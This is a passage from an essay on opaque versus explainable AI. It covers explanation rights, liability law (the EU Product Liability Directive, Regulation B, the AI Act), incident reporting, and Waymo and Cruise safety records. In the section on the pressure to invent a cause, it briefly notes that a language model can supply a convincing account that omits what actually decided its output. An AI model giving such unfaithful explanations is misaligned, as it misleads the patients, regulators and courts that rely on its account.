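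The lack of reasons also affects everyone whom a system judges, not just those it judges wrongly. Suppose that a bank uses A or B to assess 100,000 loan applications, with the same error rates as before, and rejects 20,000. Suppose also that A can give reasons for its decisions and B can't. If a wrong decision does one unit of harm, and a rejection without reasons does u units whether or not it was correct, the totals are

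A: 2,000

B: 1,000 + 20,000 × u.

A is better if u is more than 0.05, that is, if leaving a rejected applicant without reasons is more than a twentieth as bad as a wrong decision. Many people would accept that u is this high for loans, but it may be close to zero for scans. Giving B's errors extra weight can't capture this difference, because the added penalty depends only on the number of errors, which is the same in the bank and the hospital.

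This comparison also supports Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg's criticism of a general right to an explanation. *No right to an explanation* argues that such a right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted, according to a summary by the research group MINT, *Paper in Philosophy and Phenomenological Research* (2025).

### Explanations of accidents

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, distinguish the reasons that moved someone to act from the reasons that make an action right. They note that an appeals court normally examines whether a judge's stated reasons are sound, not what went on in the judge's mind. They apply this distinction to a patient whom an algorithm has placed low in the queue for a kidney. He needs to know whether the ranking is fair, given how urgently each patient needs a kidney and how likely each transplant is to succeed. An account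 of the algorithm's calculations would not show this. An algorithm that openly penalised people who drive red sports cars would be easy to understand but still unfair. Babic and colleagues conclude that people need a right to a justification, not to an explanation.

The hospital can justify its decision to use B, but nobody can justify a misreading by either A or B, because there is no good reason to call a tumour healthy tissue. A right to a justification therefore gives B's victim no stronger complaint than A's victim has.

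After an accident, the hospital owes the patient an honest account. With B, it can still say what the software reported, who checked the scan and what the investigators tried. It can't have a duty to report a cause that competent investigators couldn't find. The NTSB did not wrong the victims' families when it admitted in 1992 that it could not explain the Colorado Springs crash.

The hospital's position is slightly different because it would choose B knowing that it could not explain about 1,000 errors a year. It could tell patients this in advance and offer A to anyone who would accept a higher risk of error for a better chance of an explanation. Few patients would take the offer, judging by the British citizens' juries, which favoured accuracy in medical situations.

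Buijsman suggests reducing the problem by using opaque AI where people can explain the final decision without it. One system for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, suggests possible diagnoses and tests that could help doctors decide between them. Doctors can then use the test results to explain their diagnosis. Similarly, if B flags a scan and a biopsy finds cancer, the biopsy explains the diagnosis. But if B misses a tumour, nobody orders a biopsy, so this approach doesn't help with the errors that matter most to the hospital.

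### The charge of a double standard

A radiologist who misses a tumour may only be able to say that they didn't see it. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) worry that people hold algorithms to an unrealistic standard because they overestimate how transparent humans are. People often misjudge their own motives and make up plausible reasons afterwards. Zerilli and colleagues think algorithms should justify decisions as people do, by citing beliefs and goals, without describing their internal workings.

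Andrea Bonezzi of New York University and colleagues found evidence that people overestimate how well they understand human decisions. *Decisions made by human experts can be as inscrutable as those made by algorithms* (Young, 2022) describes their experiments. Participants read about a human expert or an algorithm that assessed a defendant's risk of reoffending, looked for disease in an MRI scan or chose a job candidate from a video interview. In all three cases, participants thought they understood the human's process better than the algorithm's.

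Other participants first had to explain how the human or the algorithm would decide, which usually makes people more realistic about what they know. Their ratings fell for both, but further for the human, and in some cases the difference between the two disappeared.

Bonezzi and colleagues think people assume that experts reason much as they themselves do. When the researchers asked participants to think about how they differed from a radiologist, participants became less confident that they understood the radiologist. The same exercise with an algorithm did not lower their confidence that they understood the algorithm.

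The experiments suggest that a patient who prefers a radiologist's unexplained error to B's may be relying partly on an illusion, so the hospital should give no extra weight to that preference. The experiments don't show that experts and algorithms are equally hard to understand, because they measured how well people thought they understood a decision.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts for the sake of argument that humans are as opaque as AI, but thinks AI's opacity is more dangerous. Human minds evolved slowly and resemble one another, so people know roughly what kinds of mistakes to expect. AI systems change quickly, learn from very different data and have different goals. A biased recruiter will probably discriminate in familiar ways, whereas an opaque algorithm may discriminate in new ways that are harder to detect. This is a strong reason to investigate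 AI systems more closely than people, but it depends on the risk of further harm. If the hospital has already counted that risk, Hill's argument gives it no reason to add a penalty for each unexplained error.

Some philosophers defend the double standard differently, by considering machine malfunctions. If a self-driving car brakes suddenly because of a faulty sensor, saying that the car "wanted" to stop is useless. Engineers need to know how the machine works and which part failed. The kind of reasons people give one another may therefore be enough to justify a decision, but not to explain a technical accident. However, engineers need the technical explanation to prevent further accidents, and failing to find it doesn't make an accident that has already happened any worse.

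### Whether regulators should respond to public fear

People may fear B's errors more than A's even if none of these arguments justifies the fear. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that governments should often correct for such fears. People judge a danger by how easily examples come to mind, and they tend to neglect how unlikely a terrifying outcome is. A government that follows these fears may spend its money on small risks and ignore larger ones. Sunstein wants officials to respect people's informed values but not their factual mistakes, and to use cost-benefit analysis as a check. He also accepts that even unjustified fear is a harm.

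Slovic, who linked dread and unfamiliarity to the alarm that accidents cause, has long argued that the public has a richer idea of risk than experts do. People care whether they chose a risk, whether they can control it and who bears it, none of which a count of deaths captures. Kahan, Slovic and colleagues argue in *Fear of Democracy* (2006), a reply to Sunstein, that fears often express people's views about how society should be organised. They object that officials who treat these views as mistakes give experts power over questions of value on which experts have no special authority.

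Both points can apply to B. A patient who fears it because they think it makes more errors than A is wrong, and the hospital should correct them. Another patient may know the figures and still not want their health to depend on a system nobody understands. This is a value, and the hospital should respect it where it can, for example by letting that patient choose A. Requiring A for everyone is much harder to justify, because patients who don't share this value would face a higher risk. Where everyone has to use the same system, as with air traffic control, a public decision about such values is more defensible.

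Even a legitimate fear can lead a regulator to count the same harm twice. Suppose people in a survey consider one unexplained error as bad as 2.5 explained ones. When the regulator asks why, they divide the extra weight of 1.5 among their reasons as follows.

| Reason for the extra weight | Extra weight | Where the hospital already counts it |
|---|---|---|
| More failures may follow | 0.6 | Chance of a hidden defect |
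| Engineers can't fix the cause | 0.4 | B's lower repair rate |
| Nobody will notice the error in time | 0.3 | B's lower catch rate |
| Being harmed by something nobody understands is worse in itself | 0.2 | Nowhere |

Suppose the hospital has already added 400 errors to B's 1,000 for the first three reasons (hidden defects, slow repairs and uncaught errors), while A's total is still 2,000. If the regulator then multiplies B's 1,400 by 2.5, B's total rises to 3,500, making A look much better. But this counts the first three reasons twice. Only the last reason is new, so the regulator should multiply by 1.2 at most. B's total is then 1,680, and B is still the better choice. These figures are invented, but double counting is a real danger, because people seem to fear unfamiliar technologies partly as a sign of accidents to come.

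The hospital should also count the effects of fear only once. If 2,000 patients avoid screening because they fear B, and 1% of them have cancer, 20 cancers go undetected. The hospital should add those 20 missed cancers and some allowance for the anxiety to B's total, but it should not also multiply B's errors by a penalty for public fear.

A survey could measure the last row of the table directly by describing the two women with the same missed tumour and stating that the cause makes no difference to anyone else. The earlier surveys on AI and explanations did not include that comparison.

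## Who answers for a failure nobody can explain

Suppose the woman whose tumour B missed sues for compensation. In most legal systems, she has to show that someone was careless or supplied a defective product, and that the carelessness or defect harmed her. A patient harmed by A may find this fairly easy, at least if the hospital knew about the weakness behind the error and did nothing. B's patient can prove that B was wrong, but as long as nobody knows why, she can't easily say what anyone should have done differently.

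### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". He started from the common view that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control it. The maker of an ordinary machine knows how it will behave and explains this to the operator in a manual. Neither of them can fully predict how a learning machine will behave, because that depends on what it has learned. Matthias therefore thought it would be unfair to blame either of them for the harm it does. He concluded that society would have to give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of their actions.

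Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, agree that the usual methods of assigning fault work badly for AI agents, because no single person controls everything that shapes an agent's actions. But they object to treating a system's "autonomy" as settling the question of who is at fault. If an agent deletes a company's live database, someone gave it permission to delete things, someone designed its training and someone approved its use.

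Similarly, the hospital's managers could not have predicted that B would misread this woman's scan, but they knew it would misread about 1,000 scans a year and chose it anyway. They can answer for that choice by showing the test results, the alternatives they considered and the checks they set up. If they never tested B on their own scanners, they were arguably careless, whether or not anyone can explain the error. If they chose well, they can justify the choice to the patient, but she gets no compensation because nobody did anything wrong.

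An organisation can also decide in advance who will answer for which risk. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models must assign four responsibilities, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026): overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the work on them, and providing assurance. They must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. A hospital could make similar appointments for B, so that its patients would at least know whom to ask.

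### Inferring carelessness from the accident

Courts dealt with unexplained accidents long before AI. In *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window in Liverpool onto a man in the street. He could not show what the staff had done wrong, but the judges let him win because barrels rarely fall out of windows unless someone is careless, and the owner had offered no other explanation. Lawyers call this inference *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". To apply it, American courts have traditionally required that the accident be of a kind that rarely happens without carelessness, that the defendant controlled whatever caused the harm, and that the claimant did not contribute to it.

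The Supreme Court of California relaxed the second condition in *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944). A patient had woken from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder and could not know who had hurt him, because he had been unconscious. The court let his claim go ahead against the doctors and nurses involved and expected them to explain what had happened.

B's patient would probably fail on the first condition. Suppose that 5% of hospitals use B carelessly, and that careless use raises its error rate from 1% to 3%. By Bayes' rule, a misreading then raises the odds that the hospital was careless from 5:95 to 15:95, a probability of about 14%. Most misreadings would happen at careful hospitals, whereas careful surgeons hardly ever leave a sponge inside a patient. The inference of carelessness would be stronger if B had called every scan normal for a whole night, because a hospital monitoring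 its software should have noticed.

### Liability without fault

Under strict liability, a defendant pays even if nobody was careless. In its purest form, which courts apply to activities such as blasting, B's patient would have to show only that the misreading harmed her, not why it happened.

Makers of products usually face a milder rule, under which they pay without fault but only if the product was defective. A defect can be hard to prove. Many American courts expect a claimant who objects to a product's design to describe a safer one, and B's patient can't do that if nobody knows what went wrong inside B. Courts sometimes let a jury infer a defect that nobody has identified, for example when the brakes of a nearly new car fail and misuse is unlikely. That inference is harder to draw from one of B's errors, because brakes should almost never fail, while B's maker may have told the hospital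 to expect errors on 1% of scans.

### The EU's presumptions of defect and causation

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, explicitly treats software as a product. It makes manufacturers liable for deaths and injuries that their defective products cause, even if the manufacturers were not at fault. The patient must still prove the defect, the harm and the link between them, but the directive makes the defect and the link easier to prove.

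She can first ask the court to order B's maker to disclose relevant evidence. The court must do so if she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, and if the maker fails to comply, the court presumes that B was defective. According to the explanatory recitals published by the Council of the EU, the maker may have to compile new documents from its records. The court also presumes a defect if B lacks logging that safety law requires.

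Another presumption covers obvious malfunctions, such as the recitals' example of a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. Missing a tumour that any medical student would have seen might qualify, but missing a faint 9 mm tumour that trained radiologists often can't see would not.

The most important rule for B's patient applies when technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The court must then presume the defect, the causal link or both, if she shows that what it presumes is likely. The recitals mention machine learning as a source of this difficulty. She doesn't have to explain how B works or why it makes her case hard to prove.

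She does have to show that a defect is likely, and the directive gives no figure for "likely". In the earlier example, one odd, unexplained failure raised the probability of a hidden defect from 1% to 17%, which is probably too low. But suppose the maker has to disclose an equally odd failure at another hospital. If the two failures are independent evidence, each 20 times likelier with the defect, the odds of a defect rise to 400:99, a probability of about 80%. Access to the maker's records could therefore help her more than the presumption does.

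If the court accepts that B was defective, and the patient's harm is typical of that defect, it presumes that the defect caused the harm. Late diagnosis, for example, is a typical harm from software that misses tumours. The patient may still have to prove how much worse the delay made her illness. The maker owes her the same amount even if a radiologist also overlooked the tumour.

B's maker can try to rebut any of these presumptions, for instance by showing that a clerk attached the wrong patient's scan. It can also argue that science was not advanced enough for anyone to discover that the defect existed. The maker can't use that defence if a large test would have shown that B misses a certain kind of tumour, even if nobody could have explained why. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that Finland excludes this defence altogether, while Germany keeps it for most products.

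A harder question for her is what counts as a defect. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people have a right to expect. A better product doesn't by itself prove that lack, so A is not defective just because B makes half as many errors. B's maker can argue that patients should expect an error rate of 1% if the maker stated it honestly and doctors consider it acceptable. Courts will have to decide whether software that performs as advertised is defective whenever it hurts someone.

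The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, and older products stay under the 1985 rules. Member states have until 9 December to adopt it, but several will be late. Reed Smith found around August that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had adopted it and that twelve countries had draft laws. Germany has since adopted it too, publishing its law on 27 October. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament on 4 December. Until a country adopts the directive, patients there generally can't rely on it directly against a private company.

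A hospital that only uses B is not liable under these rules, though it could be if it built the software for its own use or substantially modified it. To sue the hospital, the patient normally has to prove fault under national law. In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made some of these claims easier, partly by letting courts presume a link between a defendant's fault and an AI system's output. It withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a parliamentary debate in October 2026 in which Socialists and Greens called for new liability rules and the centre-right opposed more regulation.

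### What an unexplained error costs

These rules affect how much A and B cost the hospital, maker or insurer that has to pay. Suppose one error in ten leads to a compensation claim, and each successful claim costs €100,000. A would then lead to 200 claims a year and B to 100. The success rates in the table are invented.

| Rule | Successful claims, A | Successful claims, B | Cost of A | Cost of B |
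|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient must prove carelessness | 80 of 200 | 5 of 100 | €8 million | €0.5 million |
| Court presumes a defect if proof is too difficult | 80 of 200 | 40 of 100 | €8 million | €4 million |
| Payment for every harmful error | 200 of 200 | 100 of 100 | €20 million | €10 million |

If patients must prove carelessness, the average error costs €4,000 with A and €500 with B, because people injured by inexplicable errors usually lose in court. Under the presumption, the average error costs €4,000 with either system.

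An inexplicable error could cost more than an explicable one if B's maker had more trouble rebutting the presumption. A's maker can sometimes prove that a clerk or a scanner was to blame, but B's maker often has no evidence to offer. For B to cost more in total, though, its patients would have to win more than 80 of their 100 claims. Insurers might also charge more for B because a hidden defect would produce many claims at once. A defect that caused 5,000 extra errors would lead to 500 extra claims, and if 40% of those succeeded, the bill would rise by €20 million.

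Under the EU directive, the maker pays these amounts, and they affect the hospital only if the maker raises its price. The hospital's own liability still depends mainly on fault, so an inexplicable failure may well still cost it less in court than an explicable one.

Fault rules can also discourage investigation. If engineers find the cause of an error and the hospital doesn't act on it, the next claimant can use their finding as evidence. A firm that never looks for causes has less to disclose. The directive's penalties for withholding evidence and failing to keep required logs address only part of this problem, because a firm can keep complete logs without ever studying them.

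### Legal rights to reasons

Some laws give people a right to know the reasons for a decision even if it was correct and harmed no one. The moral case for this right is stronger for loans and jobs than for scans, and the laws mostly reflect that difference.

*Automated credit assessment* (2025), from the Court of Justice of the EU, summarises the main European ruling, in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that EU data protection law entitles the customer to a description of the procedure and principles "actually applied", clear enough to show which personal data the firm used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, but telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result may help. A firm that claims the information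 is a trade secret must show it to a court or regulator, which then decides how much the customer can see.

A bank could often tell a rejected applicant what would have changed the decision, even with an opaque system such as B. If it reruns the application with the income raised by 10% and B accepts it, the bank can tell the applicant so without understanding B's inner workings. The same method is nearly useless to a patient, who learns nothing from hearing that a scan with different brightness values would have produced a different reading.

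This right covers decisions based solely on automated processing. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that the court has interpreted this broadly, to include credit scores on which another company "draws strongly". If a radiologist reads each scan and makes the final decision, the rule probably would not apply to the hospital.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions in which a person took part. It applies when a decision based on certain high-risk systems, including many that assess borrowers or job applicants, significantly affects someone. The affected person can ask the organisation using the system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Software that reads medical scans is normally on a separate list, for regulated products such as medical devices, which Article 86 doesn't cover.

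It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, this year's amendments postponed the main rules for the first group of high-risk systems to December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), provisions that the amendments did not postpone began to apply on 2 August 2026. This suggests the right already exists. But the postponed rules include those that determine which systems are high-risk, so a bank could argue that Article 86 covers nothing until those rules apply.

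American lenders have had to give reasons for much longer. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B, a lender that refuses an application must give the applicant the specific main reasons, or explain how to get them. It can't just say the applicant's score was too low. The reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered, but the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said in 2022 that a lender can't use its model's complexity as an excuse. The bureau has since withdrawn much of its older guidance, but the duty to give reasons comes from the statute and the regulation.

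Even an accurate notice can leave a lot unexplained. The official commentary on Regulation B lets a lender choose its reasons by comparing the applicant with either everyone who applied or those who barely qualified. Suppose an applicant scores 20 points for income and 15 for credit history. People who barely qualified average 30 and 20, so income is the larger shortfall. All applicants average 24 and 27, so against them credit history is. The lender could honestly give either as the first reason. With an opaque model, it must also estimate how much each factor contributed, and different methods can give different estimates.

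### Duties to report and investigate

Laws on serious incidents also differ in whether a company has to look for a cause.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Deadline for the report | Duty to find the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Tied to the postponed high-risk rules | Normally 15 days, 10 after a death | The provider must investigate, but need not succeed |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | None |
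| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | None |

Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, the provider must report an incident once it establishes that the system caused it, or is reasonably likely to have caused it, even if it doesn't know why the system failed. It must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause. For medical devices, the Act leaves most incident reports to the EU's device rules, which also require the manufacturer to investigate and send the authorities a final report.

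The two American laws apply to developers of the most advanced general-purpose models and cover incidents such as loss of control over a model that leads to death or injury. A tumour that B missed would not trigger either law. In California, the report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a short, plain description. New York requires similar information. The EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models goes further and calls for a root-cause analysis in companies' reports of serious incidents.

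A duty to report the event is the easiest one for a company to meet honestly when it doesn't know the cause. The company can file within 72 hours or 15 days and say it is still investigating. A duty to investigate takes more work with B than with A, because the search may take months and find nothing.

### The pressure to invent a cause

Any rule that rewards an explanation also rewards a false one that people believe. In the table, B's maker loses 40 claims a year under the presumption. If it defeated half of them with a plausible story about badly positioned patients, it would save €2 million. This could happen without anyone lying, because engineers who want an answer may settle for the first one that fits, and a language model can easily supply a convincing account that leaves out what decided its output. Even with no such claims to defeat, Anthropic published the explanation of its models'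 conduct that it later withdrew.

The Court of Justice and Regulation B both require reasons to be true. A rejected applicant has no way to check them, but a regulator could. If a bank's notice gives income and credit history as the reasons, the regulator can have the bank rerun the application with both improved. If the system still rejects it by as wide a margin as before, the notice is probably wrong. Where national procedure allows it, a court could order a similar test of whatever cause B's maker gives for the misreading of the woman's scan.

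Regulators can also reduce the pressure by accepting "cause unknown" as an answer, provided the company shows what it tried. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, an Austrian court had already found that the firm should at least have explained properly why it could not provide the information. B's maker could meet a comparable standard by listing the causes it tested, the scans it used and the results, so outside investigators could repeat the tests or test causes the maker had missed.

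## Self-driving cars as a test of the choice

Driverless taxis are a real example of the hospital's choice. Waymo runs them in several American cities. Its cars crash less often than human drivers do, but they sometimes make mistakes that an attentive driver would rarely make. Companies must report crashes to the federal government, and passers-by film the odder mistakes, so the public can see a good deal of both.

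Waymo's cars and human drivers don't match A and B exactly. The cars make rarer and stranger errors than human drivers do, but they record what their sensors detect, so engineers can often find the cause.

### Fewer crashes than human drivers

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It counts their crashes regardless of fault and compares them with those average drivers would have had over the same distance. The human figures come from police records and mileage estimates for the areas where Waymo operates. They exclude freeways and give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. Roughly a third of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo raises the human figure for injuries to allow for them. The table converts Waymo's results into numbers of crashes.

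| Type of crash | Average human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Cyclist injured | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcyclist injured | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Human drivers have 5.6 times as many injury crashes per mile as Waymo, a much wider gap than the factor of two between A and B. A city that counted each Waymo injury crash as heavily as five human ones would still choose Waymo.

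Waymo did this analysis itself, although its researchers have published the method in a peer-reviewed journal, most recently with data from 56.7 million miles. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, reached a similar result by a different method. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read companies' descriptions of their crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. In about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 64 crashes that met or might have met this standard, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same places. The reduction was 68% overall and 81% for injury crashes. The overall reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo did slightly worse than human drivers, but it had only two crashes there.

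In many of the remaining crashes, another driver hits the Waymo. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars rear-ended another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) shows the same pattern across all the American companies that report driverless crashes. In the more serious rear-end crashes, the driverless car was hit from behind about eight times as often as it hit the vehicle ahead.

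Part of the drop in injuries has nothing to do with driving. Almost half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS sample were empty when they crashed, so fewer people could get hurt. Jang estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of the difference between driverless and human-driven cars in how often a crash injures someone. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with airbag deployments have fallen by about as much as injury crashes. Empty cars therefore can't explain most of the reduction in injuries, though they make the figures look somewhat better than they should.

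The human average also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so beating it doesn't prove that Waymo drives better than a sober, attentive driver. The comparison covers no freeways and hardly any snow. It also doesn't apply to other companies, which don't publish the mileage needed to calculate a rate. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) warns that the federal reporting system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

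For the hospital's question, the most important limit is that Waymo's crash record combines all its software versions. A record like this is good evidence about the cars' average safety over several years but poor evidence about a recent update. If a new version doubled the injury rate over its first 5 million miles, it would add only about three crashes to the 183.

### What the data show about deaths

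Waymo doesn't compare deaths separately because it considers its mileage too low. In the IIHS figures, human drivers had 4,895 involvements in fatal crashes in 222 billion miles, or one per 45 million miles. Waymo had none in 50 million miles, but a fleet with the human rate would have had a 33% chance of the same result. By the rule of three, Waymo would need about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that its rate was below the human one. In *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman puts the requirement at about 300 million miles, because he sets the target at one fatal crash per 100 million miles.

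Waymo's cars have since driven much further and been involved in at least one fatal crash. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and one person died. Since Waymo counts deaths under "serious injury or worse", at most three of the crashes in its comparison can have been fatal, unless Waymo is missing a police report. At the IIHS rate, human drivers would have had about six fatal crashes over the same distance. If all three were fatal, a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had about a 15% chance of having so few. If only one was fatal, the chance would be about 2%.

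The data therefore suggest fewer deaths but don't settle the question. CleanTechnica's *why autonomous vehicles need billions of miles* (2025) calls for far more driving. That is reasonable for detecting a small improvement or a very rare defect, but detecting a large improvement takes less. The doubt in Zipper's title, *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (2026), is still fair for deaths, but the evidence for fewer injuries in Waymo's cities is now strong.

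### Mistakes an attentive driver would rarely make

In December 2023, a Waymo in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that was being towed backwards at an angle across two lanes. A few minutes later, a second Waymo hit the same pickup. The software had wrongly predicted the pickup's path because the pickup wasn't facing the way it was moving. Nobody was hurt, and Waymo corrected the software and recalled 444 cars. Two human drivers would hardly ever make this mistake one after the other, but cars running the same software will repeat it whenever they meet the same situation.

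The failure was strange but explicable, and engineers could test the repair with other badly towed vehicles. Two years later, in December 2025, a power cut switched off traffic lights across San Francisco, and many Waymos stopped in the road. According to Waymo, its cars could treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent requests to remote staff for confirmation. So many requests arrived at the same time that the responses were delayed. A test with one car and one broken light would not have revealed the problem. Crash statistics also reveal little about it, because a car that blocks a street may delay an ambulance without hitting anything.

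### The school buses

American drivers must generally stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, because children may be crossing. In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, opened an investigation after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo driving around a stopped bus. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) describes a defect that could make a car slow down or stop for a school bus and then pass it.

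*La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that schools in Austin recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta recorded six. Waymo finished installing new software on 17 November 2025 and filed a formal recall on 10 December. The recall covered 3,067 cars (Wilson, 2026, *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*). Waymo mentioned no collisions in the filing, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

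The violations continued. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a "recall query" into 2,895 cars, about three-quarters of Waymo's fleet, to determine whether the repair was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the agency has not published the total number of incidents. NHTSA has said only that most happened after 17 November 2025. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026. The query has not yet produced a finding, and the cars are still carrying passengers.

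The repair was plainly incomplete, but it may still have helped, even though most of the incidents came after it. Suppose NHTSA counted 20 violations before the repair and 30 after it. If Waymo's cars met three times as many stopped buses in the later period, because it was longer and the fleet had grown, the rate per bus fell by half. People may also have reported more violations after hearing about the problem. On the other hand, the lack of citations since March doesn't rule out violations that no officer or camera recorded. To measure how well the repair worked, NHTSA needs to know how many stopped buses the cars met, as well as how many they passed.

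School transport officials estimate that American drivers pass stopped school buses tens of millions of times a year, usually through impatience or inattention. Stopping for the bus and then driving past it is a much odder mistake. Nineteen violations would be an appalling record for one driver, but by June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 21 million miles in Austin, roughly what 1,500 Americans drive in a year. It is better to treat the software as 1,500 drivers when comparing harm, but it is closer to one driver when predicting what happens after a repair, because a single change affects every car.

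Austin's school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were getting on and off buses. This would have contained the failure whatever its cause, as the steel box did with the 787's batteries. Waymo declined and relied on its software repair instead. Since violations continued, the district's proposal looks better, at least until Waymo could show that the new software worked.

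In Smart Cities Dive, Jonathan Adkins, the head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, says regulators should rely on data from millions of miles and avoid "overreactions caused by a single viral video". He is right that injury rates should be compared this way. But crash data could not have revealed the school-bus defect before a collision, and a single video was enough to start an investigation.

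### The Cruise crash

Waymo's main rival in San Francisco was Cruise, which General Motors controlled. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver there hit a woman crossing a street and knocked her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked but still hit her, and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. The human driver fled the scene.

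Engineers hired by Cruise later found that the car had mistaken the impact for a collision with its side. Pulling out of traffic is sensible after a minor side collision, but an attentive driver would have realised that they had hit somebody and stayed where they were. The dragging, though horrifying, was therefore another failure with a traceable cause.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) met Cruise the next day. The DMV says that Cruise showed a video that ended when the car first stopped, and that the DMV learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise maintained that it had shown the whole video. A law firm hired by Cruise found that staff had relied on the video to show what happened in meetings with regulators, sometimes over a poor internet connection, and had not mentioned the dragging. The firm blamed bad judgement and did not find that staff had intended to deceive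 anyone. The DMV received the full video on 13 October and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

Cruise did not lose its permits over the first impact alone, since the DMV knew about it for three weeks while the cars kept running. A human driver had caused that impact, and the Cruise car had little time to react. The effects of the dragging and the disclosure are harder to separate, because the DMV cited both, finding that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The DMV was also already worried about Cruise and had made it halve its fleet in August after other incidents.

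Within weeks of the dragging, Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would stay still after this kind of collision. Its later fines were for what it left out of its reports. It paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete reporting, and a $500,000 criminal fine after admitting that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation.

The DMV might have suspended the permits for the dragging alone, but a company that had fixed the fault and fully reported the crash would have had a much better chance of getting them back. If a company leaves out the worst part of one crash, regulators have to wonder what is missing from its other reports, even after it updates the software. Cruise never resumed driverless rides, and General Motors stopped funding the service in December 2024.

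### How much safer people want the cars to be

People tend to demand more of automated cars than of human drivers. In three studies with 4,566 participants, reported in 2021, Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan found that people were reluctant to use automated cars unless the cars were extremely safe. The researchers attribute this partly to algorithm aversion and partly to most people's belief that they drive better than average. Neither bias was easy to overcome, and the researchers suggest that advocates may be wrong to emphasize safety so much when promoting the cars.

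The demand makes sense given that belief. Someone who thinks they crash half as often as the average driver would see no safety gain in a car that is 40% safer than average. They would want a reduction of more than 50% before letting the car drive. If most drivers think this way, most will reject a car that would make the roads safer overall, even though many of them overestimate how safely they drive.

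In an earlier survey in China, Peng Liu and colleagues asked 499 people whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk from either human-driven or self-driving cars. Self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe to be equally tolerable, which means a 75 to 80% reduction in risk. Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes meets this standard, but its 68% reduction in the crashes covered by the IIHS study does not. Half the participants hoped for a risk about 100 times lower than that of current traffic, and both reductions fall far short of that.

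In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, Adkins complains that Americans expect automated cars to be "flawless" while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. The surveys support him, but they don't show how much of the demand has to do with explanations. Liu and colleagues varied the risk and the type of car, not whether anyone could explain a crash, so their factor of four or five doesn't measure the extra weight that an inexplicable error deserves.

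### Early deployment and shared defects

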